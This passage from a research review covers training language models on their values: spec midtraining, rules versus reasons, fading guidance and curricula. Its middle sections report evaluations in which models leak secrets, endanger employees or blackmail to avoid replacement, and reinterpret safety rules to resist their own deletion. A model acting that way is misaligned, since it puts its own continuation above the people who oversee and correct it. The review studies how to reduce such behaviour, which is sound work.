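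Prompts for self-explanation have a better record, with an average effect of g = 0.55 over 69 comparisons. In the breakdown by Clearing House Unterricht, the effect was 0.67 when the comparison group got no explanation and 0.35 when it got an instructional one. This suggests students gain more from producing an explanation than from reading one, although the 0.35 figure comes from only six studies. Prompts that asked students to conceptualise the material had larger effects (0.87) than prompts that asked them to justify something (0.42). Some of the benefit may come from extra time. The effect was 0.72 in the 16 studies where the self-explaining group spent longer and 0.41 in the five where both groups spent the same time, though this difference was not statistically significant.

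A common account is that instructional explanations disappoint because students read them superficially, feel that they make sense, and retain little. Fine-tuning has no equivalent of skimming, and a model learns nothing lasting from producing an explanation unless a developer then trains it on that explanation. The finding that people learn better from explaining things to themselves than from instruction is therefore weak evidence about SFT. The difference between conceptual and procedural knowledge is more likely to apply, because it depends on what an explanation contains rather than on the learner's effort. It suggests using explanations to teach what a principle is and examples to teach how to apply it.

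### Two values from the same cheese preferences

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) divides training in roughly this way. It adds a midtraining stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its model spec. These include internal memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. The model then learns from demonstrations as usual.

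In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues used chats in which the assistant states cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. A developer might use these chats to teach a model to prefer affordable and accessible things, but they also fit a preference for American things, or a taste in cheese that has no wider meaning. The researchers wrote two specs, one explaining the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

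The two models learned different values. The first preferred more affordable items in areas the chats didn't cover, such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed these values less strongly.

Bayes' rule shows why the documents could make this difference. Let A be the rule "prefer what is affordable", B the rule "prefer what is American", and D the cheese data. Then

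$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If both rules predict the cheese choices equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, so the odds between A and B stay the same no matter how many chats of this kind we add. Midtraining changes the second ratio, which is the odds before any demonstrations. The equation is a useful guide to what documents can and can't do, though fine-tuning isn't exact Bayesian inference.

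According to The Decoder, the documents also had to present the behaviour as a direct consequence of the value. It wasn't enough for the two to appear together in the training data. A memo that mentions cream cheese in one paragraph and low prices in the next would presumably do little, but one that says the assistant recommends cream cheese because most people can afford it should do more.

The cheese result has proved only partly repeatable. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, reran the experiment on six models, reconstructing what they could not obtain of the original data and scoring code. They point out that documents praising America may make a model more pro-American whatever happens in fine-tuning. To show that the documents change what the model learns from the cheese chats, they calculated

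$$\big[T(\text{both}) - T(\text{chats only})\big] - \big[T(\text{documents only}) - T(\text{neither})\big]$$

where T measures how strongly the model shows the value. A positive result means that the documents have more effect when the chats follow.

Of the twelve results (six models, two values), six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama had the largest effect for America (0.16) and none for affordability, while Mistral's Nemo had the largest for affordability (0.20) and none for America. In three models, the America documents produced stronger pro-American sentiment without the cheese chats than with them. Each condition had only one training run, so some of this variation may be chance. Stated reasons can settle an ambiguity in the demonstrations, but a developer can't count on this for a given model and value.

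### The test on agentic misalignment

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem, writing a spec about self-preservation and a model protecting its own goals. The spec explains how fear of termination can distort judgement, and why "the end justifies the means" is poor reasoning for a model that knows little about its situation. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

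The demonstrations were single exchanges in which the assistant followed the spec. The agentic misalignment evaluation tested whether the model would take harmful actions, such as leaking company secrets or endangering an employee, to avoid being replaced. To do well, the model had to apply what it learned from short chats to long tasks with tools, recognize the harmful options without anyone pointing them out, and accept being replaced.

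The main comparison was with demonstrations that included step-by-step reasoning about the spec, a method based on the SFT stage of deliberative alignment. The table gives misalignment rates in per cent. Baines and colleagues later remeasured the published models, and the columns marked "repeat" show their figures.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Repeat | Qwen3-32B | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 68 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
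| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48 | 48 | 14 | 14 |
| Spec documents, then demonstrations with reasoning | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

The documents made a very large difference to Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, most of the improvement came from the demonstrations, and in the repeat the documents lowered the rate by only about three points. Li and colleagues write that neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to the combination, but that claim is hard to defend for Qwen3 given the figures from the repeat.

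They also compared teaching principles separately with including reasoning in the demonstrations. On both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, models trained on the spec documents and then on demonstrations without reasoning behaved better than models trained only on demonstrations with reasoning. A principle can therefore improve conduct even when no demonstration mentions it. This could help with oversight, because developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and some worry that training directly on that reasoning makes it a less reliable guide. With spec documents, developers may be able to avoid training on the reasoning.

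Li and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Adding the documents reduced misalignment at every size. On Qwen2.5, the combination matched demonstrations alone with about 40 times less fine-tuning data. On Qwen3, it needed about 60 times less when the demonstrations had no reasoning and 10 times less when they did. These figures exclude the documents, which also cost money to generate and train on. The method therefore saves money mainly when good demonstrations are expensive or when one set of documents can support many rounds of fine-tuning.

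Qwen3 came close to zero misalignment with or without the documents after fine-tuning on enough demonstrations that included reasoning. The principles may add nothing once a developer has plenty of well-reasoned examples, or the evaluation may have become too easy to show a difference. Li and colleagues call for harder evaluations to find out.

The order of training differed between the two experiments. In replies to readers of the *Model Spec Midtraining* post, the researchers explain that they normally train on the documents before the model has learned to be an assistant, as they did with Llama. For the misalignment test, they started from instruction-tuned models because they wanted to know whether the method could improve production models. The experiments don't test one reader's argument that a model should learn its spec before it has any idea of itself, since it might otherwise treat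 the documents as a temporary role.

### Rules, reasons and more rules

A developer writing a spec has to decide how much of it should be rules and how much explanation. Those who favour explanation argue that a model given the reasons for its rules can work out what to do when no rule applies. Those who favour rules reply that values are vague, and a longer list of explicit rules covers more situations and leaves less to interpretation.

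Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules until it was as long as the second. They generated equal amounts of documents and demonstrations from each spec, so neither spec length nor the amount of data should explain a difference between the second and third.

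Both longer specs lowered the average misalignment rate compared with the five bare rules. The clearest advantage for reasons was in what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify something harmful. The Decoder gives the example of a model that describes its own deletion as an irreversible action, which one of its rules is supposed to prevent. Rates of policy misuse were as follows:

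| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Giving the reason for a rule could prevent this. Suppose an agent has a rule to avoid irreversible actions. Taken literally, the rule could cover the agent's own deletion. If the spec adds that the rule exists so that people can correct mistakes, including the agent's own, then using it to resist those people makes no sense. A subrule exempting shutdown would block the same argument, but only if the writer had anticipated it.

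The results still considerably support detailed rules. Adding subrules to the short list improved results for both models, and Qwen3 then showed only 2% policy misuse. The Decoder also reports that concrete guidance worked better than general principles such as "behave like an ethical human". All three specs contained the same five rules, so the experiment tested what to add to rules and doesn't support dropping them.

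Rules have advantages that a misalignment rate doesn't capture. Anyone can check whether a model followed "don't give refunds after 30 days", but people will disagree about whether it followed "treat customers fairly". Some rules are also just conventions. A shop could have chosen 28 days instead, so a model can't work out the number by thinking about fairness. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a document that contains "both background values and explicit, legible rules" and gives the public something definite to criticise.

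*SpecAlign* (2026) turns a provider's own long, complex specification documents into preference pairs, focusing on cases near the boundaries of rules. Models trained on these pairs followed their specifications more precisely without losing general ability or becoming overcautious. For a company that updates its policies often, such a model may be more useful than one with a subtle understanding of ethics.

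Reasons can also mislead a model if they don't say when they stop applying. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to teach "appropriate agency" to Gemini 3 Flash with examples in which the assistant asked for clarification of vague requests. Each example was sensible, but the model began asking for clarification all the time, even of "What is 1+1?". The researchers came to suspect that a short list of traits is a poor basis for training documents. Their most successful traits document also explained how to weigh one trait against another and when not to act on a trait. They didn't test the effect of these additions separately, but the result suggests that a good explanation includes the cases where the principle shouldn't be followed.

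### Reasons in preference pairs and critiques

A preference pair doesn't state why the chosen response is better, so a model may learn to favour length instead of honesty. A developer could attach a rationale e that names the relevant difference, and train the model to produce it alongside the ordinary DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(e \mid x, y_w, y_l)\big]$$

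Here γ sets the weight given to the rationale. Critique training is similar but uses a single response. The model receives a prompt and an answer, which may be flawed, and learns to assess the answer rather than write a better one. Both methods train the model to explain a judgement, which may not improve its own first answers.

SpecAlign uses reasons earlier, when the written rule determines which response counts as better. The loss of an ordinary preference pair contains only the two responses. The most direct evidence on whether the comparison itself helps comes from Google DeepMind researchers, who compared SFT with preference training on similar data. For each prompt, they generated the chosen response with a system prompt describing the desired trait and the rejected response without that description. Ordinary DPO mostly made the rejected responses less likely without making the chosen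 ones more likely, which the DPO loss allows. A bounded version of DPO sometimes did marginally better than SFT, but not consistently, and it was harder to keep stable, so the researchers concluded that it wasn't worth the extra effort.

Those pairs contained no rationales, so the result doesn't show whether rationales would help. One could test this by training separate models on the same pairs without rationales, with correct rationales, and with rationales taken from other pairs. The third version is necessary because even a neutral extra sentence changed the result of the boxed-answer experiment. The comparison of specs is still the best-controlled evidence that reasons help, because the competing version had the same core rules, length and amount of data.

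The evidence for critiques is clearer when they are used to make training data. Google DeepMind advises developers on a tight budget to reserve their best model for criticising and rewriting draft responses. Rewriting a bad draft can produce a better answer than the same model would write in one attempt, possibly because flaws are easier to spot in a written draft. Kutasov and colleagues also found this step decisive for difficult advice. However, the final model is trained only on the improved responses, so these results support editing the data but are not evidence for training on critiques.

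### Whether models act on principles or recite them

Some students can state a principle in an exam but never use it outside. Training on synthetic documents could easily produce a model with the same problem, since the training objective only rewards predicting text about good behaviour.

Google DeepMind tested what Gemini had learned by asking it abstract questions, such as "What are three important values?", and scoring how well the answers matched their traits document. Midtraining raised these scores much more than SFT did, but the first midtrained models named the traits without reliably showing them in conversation. Later versions improved on most of the behavioural tests, often adding to the gains from SFT. Those improvements took weeks of work, during which midtraining repeatedly damaged the model's general abilities.

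Kutasov and colleagues found a closer link between knowledge and conduct in models trained on documents about Claude's constitution. Models that recalled more facts from the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. But the models had seen different numbers of documents, and more documents could improve recall and behaviour independently. The researchers also found that models answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" differently. Even Claude Opus 4.5 did this, which they take as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the character in the documents.

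Their comparison of formats shows that a format can improve recall more than it improves behaviour. They turned each document into a chat in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant replies with the document's content. The original documents worked better on tests of factual recall and fabrication, but the advantage was smaller on open-ended questions. They suggest that pretraining has accustomed the model to learning facts from documents, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar claims might teach it that the assistant makes things up.

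The strongest evidence that models can recite a principle without acting on it comes from Baines and colleagues, who built a fictional world to limit the influence of pretraining. In this world, an AI clerk assigns trading runs to crews. One set of documents describes clerks who follow a charter. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it has sufficient skill, fewer than three runs that week and any required specialty. The clerk gives the run to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, with further rules for ties. Another set describes clerks who choose the cheapest crew. After midtraining, the models learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew.

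When the researchers then tested GLM-4.5-Air on cases where the motives conflicted, the documents had the intended effect. The charter model followed the charter in 90% of cases, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew in 92%. But when 164 of the examples, or 2%, favoured profit over the charter, the charter model followed the charter in only 13% of cases. It could still recall the charter's clauses, and its chat responses still expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often as before.

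This is less strange than the 2% figure makes it seem. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives, so every example that could distinguish them pointed to profit. Suppose a profit-seeking clerk would give the profitable answer nine times in ten and a charter-following clerk once in ten. By Bayes' rule, each example where the motives conflict then multiplies the odds in favour of profit by nine, and ten such examples multiply them by about 3.5 billion. Even an ideal learner with a strong initial belief in the charter would change its mind, but it would not go on professing loyalty to the charter.

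The agentic misalignment test is more troubling in this respect, because the rest of its demonstrations supported the spec. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of Qwen2.5's demonstrations with responses that violated the spec, the misalignment rate of the model trained on spec documents rose from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, the rate rose from 44% to 65%. At 20% bad demonstrations, the model trained on the documents was misaligned at least as often as the untrained model. Qwen3 was less sensitive and reached its starting rate only at 80%. The documents offered some protection throughout, but a developer who relies on them still has to search the demonstrations for examples that contradict the spec.

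Demonstrations can also weaken a principle by leaving it out. Baines and colleagues trained some of the charter models on examples that clearly favoured the charter but involved only five of its seven clauses. On the two missing clauses, GLM-4.5-Air made the right choice 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never seen the charter. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers also replaced documents in which a clerk applied those two clauses with general descriptions, so some of the apparent benefit of stating principles came from worked cases inside the documents.

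An experiment with an invented programming language, "Python 4", had a similar result. After midtraining on documents about the language, GLM-4.5-Air used four of the language's unusual rules in about 75% of suitable problems. Fine-tuning on 1,024 examples that demonstrated four other rules reduced this to 50%, and the smallest model's rate fell from 48% to 9%. A developer with room for only a few demonstrations per principle should therefore spread them over all the principles in the spec.

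The kind of training that comes afterwards also matters. Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma 4 model on the ambiguous charter examples using reinforcement learning instead of SFT. With no written reasoning, the charter documents made a difference of only 8%, compared with 34% after SFT. When the model could reason first, it often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting phrases it could only have learned from the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was not applying them.

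OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an even weaker effect in a model similar to o4-mini. OpenAI trained the model on 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which AIs behave well and the text explains why, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. On realistic agentic tests, the model did no better than one trained without the documents or one trained on scenarios in which AIs behave badly. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of constitutional documents survived reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, whereas OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. OpenAI's documents also described fictional choices rather than a spec. Principles may last only if later training gives the model occasions to apply them.

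Asking a model about its values can't show whether it will act on them, since the charter models gave much the same answers before and after they switched from following the charter to seeking profit. Baines and colleagues used a better test, keeping the charter's verdict the same while raising the price of the crew it favoured. Models trained only on ambiguous examples kept choosing that crew as the price rose, while models that had seen the 2% of profit-seeking examples abandoned it more and more often. Developers could test an honesty principle the same way, by gradually making the truth more damaging to the model's task and recording the point at which the model starts to lie.

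## Fading guidance: removing prompts, rules and hints during training

A deployed model usually has to behave well without the help it had in training, such as the relevant page of the spec in its prompt. Teachers have a similar problem, since a student who can follow a solved equation still has to solve the next one alone. One answer is to fade the guidance, giving full help at first and withdrawing it step by step.

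### Leaving out one step at a time

Renkl, Atkinson and Maier (2000), in *From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, tested fading on problems with three solution steps. Students worked through four problems of the same type:

1. a complete solution to study
2. a solution with one step left blank for the student to fill in
3. a solution with two steps left blank
4. the bare problem

The comparison group studied a complete solution and then solved a whole problem, and did this twice. Both groups had to work out six of the twelve steps themselves. The comparison group went straight from doing none of the steps in a problem to doing all of them, while the other group's share grew gradually. All the students saw the correct solution after their attempt.

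In the first experiment, two ninth-grade classes in Germany calculated the cost of running electrical devices. On new problems with the same structure (near transfer), the fading class scored 79% and the other class 62%. In the second experiment, 54 psychology students were randomly assigned to one of the two methods for a lesson on probability. The fading group scored 54% on near transfer and the other group 44%. Neither experiment found a significant difference in far transfer, and in the second the fading group did slightly worse (39% against 43%). A later paper, *Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, also describes the benefit as reliable for near transfer but not for far transfer, and adds prompts for students to identify the principle behind each step.

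Students in the second experiment's fading group got 66% of their practice steps right, compared with 52% in the other group. When Renkl and colleagues adjusted for practice accuracy, the groups no longer differed in near transfer. So fading seems to work by preventing errors during practice. Models make such errors during reinforcement learning but not during SFT.

### Expertise reversal

Fading makes sense if help becomes less useful as people learn. Expertise reversal is the stronger claim that help eventually becomes harmful. Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod tested this claim in a 2025 meta-analysis of 60 studies with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, students with little prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support (d = 0.505), while those with a lot of prior knowledge learned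 less with high support (d = −0.428). The effect of high support therefore differs between the two groups by more than 0.9 standard deviations.

The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in language and the humanities, which are probably closer to ethics than algebra is. One explanation, from cognitive load theory, is that beginners need someone to organise the material, while advanced learners have working memory to spare and may use the extra information. Another is that advanced learners lose their sense of autonomy when somebody guides them through what they already know. Prior knowledge and support both vary by degree, so a teacher can't use the meta-analysis to determine exactly when to stop helping.

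### Deleting the guidance before training

Developers often write training responses with help that the model won't have later. In context distillation, which *SkillCore* (2026) describes as transferring the behaviour that a prompt produces into the model's weights, they do the following:

1. Write some guidance g, such as a rule about when to refuse.
2. Give a model both g and a user's request x, and have it write a response y.
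3. Discard responses that don't follow the guidance.
4. Delete g and fine-tune the model on x and y alone.

The loss is

$$-\log \pi(y \mid x), \qquad y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, x)$$

so the model learns to respond to the bare request as if it had read the guidance. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) applies this to safety. A model answers harmful and harmless requests with a guideline in its prompt, and a judge keeps the responses that refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones. The model then trains on those responses without the guideline. For requests it still sometimes gets wrong, its correct and incorrect responses become preference pairs for DPO. Kutasov and colleagues used the same basic operation when they removed their ethical instructions before training on the temptation scenarios.

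*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, as fine-tuning a model to reason from an entire written policy before it responds. In the supervised fine-tuning stage, a model receives the policy in its prompt and writes both its reasoning and its answer. The developers then delete the policy from the prompt but keep the reasoning, which discusses the relevant parts of the policy. The trained model therefore has to recall the policy as well as follow it.

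Neither method is fading in the strict sense, because both remove all the guidance at once and never train the model on a prompt with only part of the guidance. The model is like a student who has no textbook and studies answers that someone else wrote with the textbook open.

Deleting guidance can also leave behind statements that refer to it. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) calls such statements context-misaligned and found them in successful training transcripts. Suppose a developer deletes the guidelines from a training example, but the response still says that "the guidelines above" rule out a request. Training on that response teaches the model to cite a source that isn't there, which is counterproductive in a dataset about honesty.

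It isn't clear that developers should remove the guidance. In *AutoMaster*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a large model carry out terminal, web search and software tasks with written advice in its system prompt, such as to check a claim against independent evidence. They then fine-tuned two smaller models on the transcripts, one version of each with the advice left in the prompt and one with it removed. The test prompts didn't include the advice, but the models trained with it still scored higher in all six comparisons, by 2.15 to 4.01 percentage points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the advice makes clear when each behaviour applies, whereas a model trained without it has to infer this from the transcript.

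Another option is to remove most but not all of the guidance. *Memento No More* (2025) removed hints from training prompts at random, and on two sets of office and tool-use tasks, a removal rate of 90% gave better results than 50%, 70% or 100%. One suggested reason is that the model keeps paying attention to its prompt if it sometimes needs the hints. That would be useful in alignment too, because a model with good values should still read its instructions. But these experiments measured task success. A model trained with ethical instructions always in its prompt might learn to behave well only when asked to, and a task score would not reveal this.

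### Shortening hints in reinforcement learning

Hint schedules are much closer to what Renkl and colleagues did. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training favours the attempts that did better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of failing eight in a row. If a hint raises its success rate to 30%, that chance falls to 6%.

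The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a hint schedule in a commercial model. The developers attach the first part of a worked-out line of reasoning to a hard question, and reveal less of it as the model improves. *UFT* (2025) gives an explicit formula. At step t of a hint phase lasting T steps, each step of the solution counts towards the length of the hint with probability

$$p_t = p_{\text{low}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_{\text{high}} - p_{\text{low}})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

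For a five-step solution, if p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the model sees an average of 4.5 steps at the start of the phase, 2.5 halfway through and 0.5 at the end. After that it gets no hints. The hints always come from the beginning of the solution and the model has to finish it, like the German ninth-graders, whose worksheets left out the last step first.

An ethical dilemma rarely has a solution to reveal line by line, but a developer could provide a checklist and gradually withdraw it. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea, which it takes from educational psychology, to open-ended tasks such as medical advice and writing. Each task has a list of criteria for a good response. Within a group of attempts, the first gets the most criteria in its prompt and the last gets none, and the numbers shrink as training goes on. A grader model scores every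 attempt against the whole list. The training update treats each response as an answer to the prompt without criteria, so the method also includes a kind of context distillation. Reducing the criteria along a smooth S-shaped curve worked best, and leaving them in place throughout was much worse. A developer could build such checklists from a constitution.

A model trained with hints can come to depend on them. In *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), models trained on a mixture of hinted and plain questions solved fewer of their training problems when the hints were removed. The number solved in at least one of eight attempts fell by 21% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 8% for one with 4 billion. With an earlier training method, the falls were 27% and 11%.

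### Cutting out written reasoning

In stepwise internalisation, the developer removes part of what the model writes rather than part of its prompt. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, began with models that write out their working. To multiply 12 by 34, such a model writes 48 + 360 and then 408. The researchers deleted the first few tokens of the working from the training data, trained for a while, deleted a few more, and continued until only the answer was left. If the working consists of tokens z₁ to z_m and the first s have gone, the loss is

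$$-\log \pi(z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m,\, y \mid x)$$

GPT-2 Small, a very small model by current standards, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy and no written working, after training that gradually removed the working from its examples. When trained on answers alone, it reached only 29% on four-digit numbers. On seven-digit numbers, removing 16 tokens of working per pass through the data gave worse results than removing 8. Even at the slower pace, training was unstable unless the researchers reset part of the training algorithm after each deletion and occasionally removed a few extra tokens early to make the next stage less abrupt.

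The gains were smaller on word problems. Mistral 7B solved 51% of grade-school problems after stepwise internalisation, compared with 38% when trained on answers alone and 68% when it could write out its working.

The method is a poor fit for alignment data because it gives up some accuracy for speed and removes the written reasoning that developers monitor. If a model behaves well because it first writes out good reasons, removing them could worsen its behavior as well as hide how it decides. The result is more useful as evidence that a model can sometimes learn a procedure gradually when it can't learn it from answers alone.

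### Gradual or abrupt?

*SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative recent experiment on fading. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on simulated household tasks, such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it away. Six files of advice gave tips such as going straight to the sink once the object is in hand. The researchers divided training into equal stages and limited how many files the model could see in each. They regularly tested the model with and without each file and kept the files that helped most. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed after training.

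| Files allowed in each stage | Tested with advice | Tested without advice |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0 | 86.3 | 87.9 |
| 6, 3, 0, chosen at random | 76.6 | 62.9 |
| 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 85.9 | 72.6 |
| 0, 0, 0 | not reported | 78.9 |

The three-stage fade clearly beat constant advice, which produced a model that did well with the advice but much worse without it. But a more gradual fade over five stages did worse than no advice at all. Dependence on the advice can't be the reason, because that model did equally badly with it. Choosing the files at random was also worse than giving none. What the researchers removed, and when, mattered more than how gradually they removed it. *Teach to Learn* (2026) also suggests that help should change as the learner improves. Models trained with hints they wrote themselves as they improved scored 50.2%, compared with 48.8% for models trained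 with fixed hints from a larger model.

Lu and colleagues compared fading the advice with keeping it constant, but not with removing it all at once halfway through training. *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers* (2026) compared gradual and sudden removal in small networks, although the help it removed was a bias built into the network, not written guidance. Smooth fades worked far better than hard switches on a memory task, but on linear regression a fade was only slightly better than training without the help at all.

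A fair comparison also has to keep the total amount of help the same, as Renkl and colleagues did with their six steps out of twelve. Otherwise, fading might do better only because it gives more or less help. *GIFT* (2026) compares gradual ways of withdrawing a teacher model's guidance with an abrupt switch, but warns that its schedules don't match total exposure to the teacher.

None of these experiments measures values. The closest, *ARC* (Tong, Tan and colleagues, 2026), trained a customer service agent with instructions about conduct, such as asking for missing information first or confirming with the user before an irreversible action, then tested it without them. The average score was 29.59 when the instructions stayed throughout training, 27.28 when they were removed gradually, and 26.97 when a random 20% were left out. Tool-use scores fell, while reasoning scores rose slightly. The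 tests mostly measured whether the agent completed its tasks, not whether it confirmed before doing something irreversible.

So gradual removal was better than constant guidance on household tasks and worse in customer service. This may be because the guidance served different purposes. Lu and colleagues' files helped the model finish the task, so it could succeed by following them without learning much. Tong and colleagues' instructions only set a style. They ensured that training compared responses of the same kind, such as one clarifying question with another, and removing them made the comparisons less fair.

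Ethical instructions could set a style or act as hints. "Be open about your reasoning" mostly sets a style, but "leave important decisions to humans" practically gives away the answer in a scenario about shutdown. In reinforcement learning, a model could earn its reward by obeying that hint and learn little about what to do without it, so fading is worth trying there. In SFT, the response is already written, so the guidance can't make the model's own attempts easier, and there is less reason to expect removing it gradually to work better than simply deleting it.

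### Is a pretrained model a beginner in ethics?

In ethics, it's especially hard to tell whether a model counts as a beginner or an advanced learner, partly because expertise involves more than knowing a procedure. *Using Worked Examples for Ill-Structured Learning Content* (2023) calls a problem ill-structured when no procedure guarantees the right solution and people have to rely on rules of thumb. Most ethical dilemmas fit this definition, and someone can know all the rules of thumb and still misjudge which one matters most.

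Pretrained models seem to know a lot about ethics but apply it unevenly, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in the blackmail scenario. No model starts out knowing a policy that a developer has invented, such as an unusual refund policy. If expertise reversal held for models, developers would give stronger models less detailed guidance about familiar norms but keep it for unfamiliar policies.

The evidence for expertise reversal in language models is thin. Li and colleagues' spec documents became almost unnecessary for Qwen3 once it had enough good demonstrations, but expertise reversal would require them to do harm. Removing hints reduced the larger model's performance less, which fits the idea that stronger learners need less support. But Chen and colleagues' guided and selected demonstrations, compared with ordinary ones, improved the 9-billion-parameter model more than the 4-billion-parameter one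 in all three types of task (by 9.0 points against 5.6 on terminal work, for example), which is the opposite of what expertise reversal predicts. Both models are small, however, and the tasks have little to do with ethics.

Working memory and autonomy, the usual explanations of expertise reversal, don't apply to SFT either. But detailed guidance could still harm a strong model, because SFT pulls a model towards its training responses even where its own would have been better, and a stronger model's own responses will more often be better. For example, a checklist that improves a weak model's advice might make a strong model's advice formulaic. To test this, researchers could train several sizes of one model on responses written with detailed guidance and, separately, on responses written with very little. If the detailed guidance helped the small models and made the large ones worse, that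 would be expertise reversal.

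## Ordering examples from easy to hard

A teacher can demand more of pupils as a course goes on by gradually removing guidance or by setting harder tasks. Pupils usually add single digits before they learn to carry, and learn to carry before they try long multiplication. Cognitive load theory offers an explanation of why this order helps. A pupil with a schema for carrying can treat it as one element, which leaves working memory free for the new steps. A pupil who starts with long multiplication has to learn the parts and how they combine at the same time.

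Curriculum learning applies the same idea to machines. In 1993, Jeffrey Elman wrote about "the importance of starting small" in neural networks, and in 2009 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced curriculum learning as a general training method. They found that training converged faster with examples ordered from easy to hard than with examples in random order. Researchers have since tried it on translation, image recognition and language model pretraining, with mixed results. In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020), Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur wrote that they knew of no ordering method that improved results consistently across contexts.

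As with worked examples, the working-memory argument doesn't apply to SFT. The SFT loss is also an average over the whole dataset, so it doesn't depend on the order of the examples. Order can matter only because each update starts from the weights produced by earlier updates. The first examples may steer the model towards a particular solution, and the last examples have effects that no later training in the run can undo. Complex skills may also depend on simpler ones in models, as they do in pupils.

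### What makes a preference pair difficult

To sort a dataset, a developer needs a difficulty score for each example. For an arithmetic problem, the developer can count the steps in the solution. A preference pair is harder to score because its difficulty depends on the two responses as well as the prompt. For example, a clinic manager might want to fill in missing dates on consent forms before an audit. If the rejected response explains how to match the ink, the pair is easy to judge. If both responses advise against adding the dates, and only the chosen one tells the manager to inform the auditor, the pair is much harder to judge, even though the dilemma is the same.

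One common score is the quality gap between the two responses. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, define it as

$$M = s_w - s_l$$

where s_w and s_l are the ratings that a judge model gave the chosen and the rejected response. A large gap means an easy pair. Preference datasets often include such ratings already, so the score costs nothing extra. Curri-DPO, one of the curriculum methods in the DPO survey by Liu and colleagues, also uses quality gaps. It ranks four responses to each prompt, then pairs the best with the worst (easy), with the third-best (medium) and with the second-best (hard). *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) applies the same principle to image generators. But as Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, point out, an "easy" pair for one prompt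 may be harder than a "hard" pair for another.

Another option is to measure how well a model already handles each pair. sDPO, also in the survey, divides the data into chunks by reward accuracy, which is how reliably a model ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. Other researchers use the DPO loss on each pair. These scores take more computation and go out of date as the model learns.

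Prompts differ in difficulty too. *mR3* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, treats prompts as harder the less often another model answered them correctly, and breaks ties by length. Ethical dilemmas rarely have an answer key, so a developer would need another measure, such as how improbable the prompt is under a reference model. The developer also has to decide whether to increase prompt difficulty or pair difficulty first. They could finish the simple prompts before starting on complex ones, or cover every prompt with obvious contrasts before adding subtle ones.

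### How Staged-Competence works

Kumar, Smith and Yadav developed a curriculum called Staged-Competence to teach models to refuse harmful requests. They used versions of three open models (LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B) that lacked their original safety training, so any refusals had to come from the experiment. After removing mislabelled pairs, they had about 11,000 pairs, each with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. The method has six steps:

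1. Give each prompt to the model before training and record its response.
2. Use a small language model, the encoder, to turn this response and the two responses in the pair into vectors that represent their meaning.
3. Calculate whether the model's own response is closer to the safe or the unsafe one.
4. Sort all the pairs by this score and divide them into three equal buckets.
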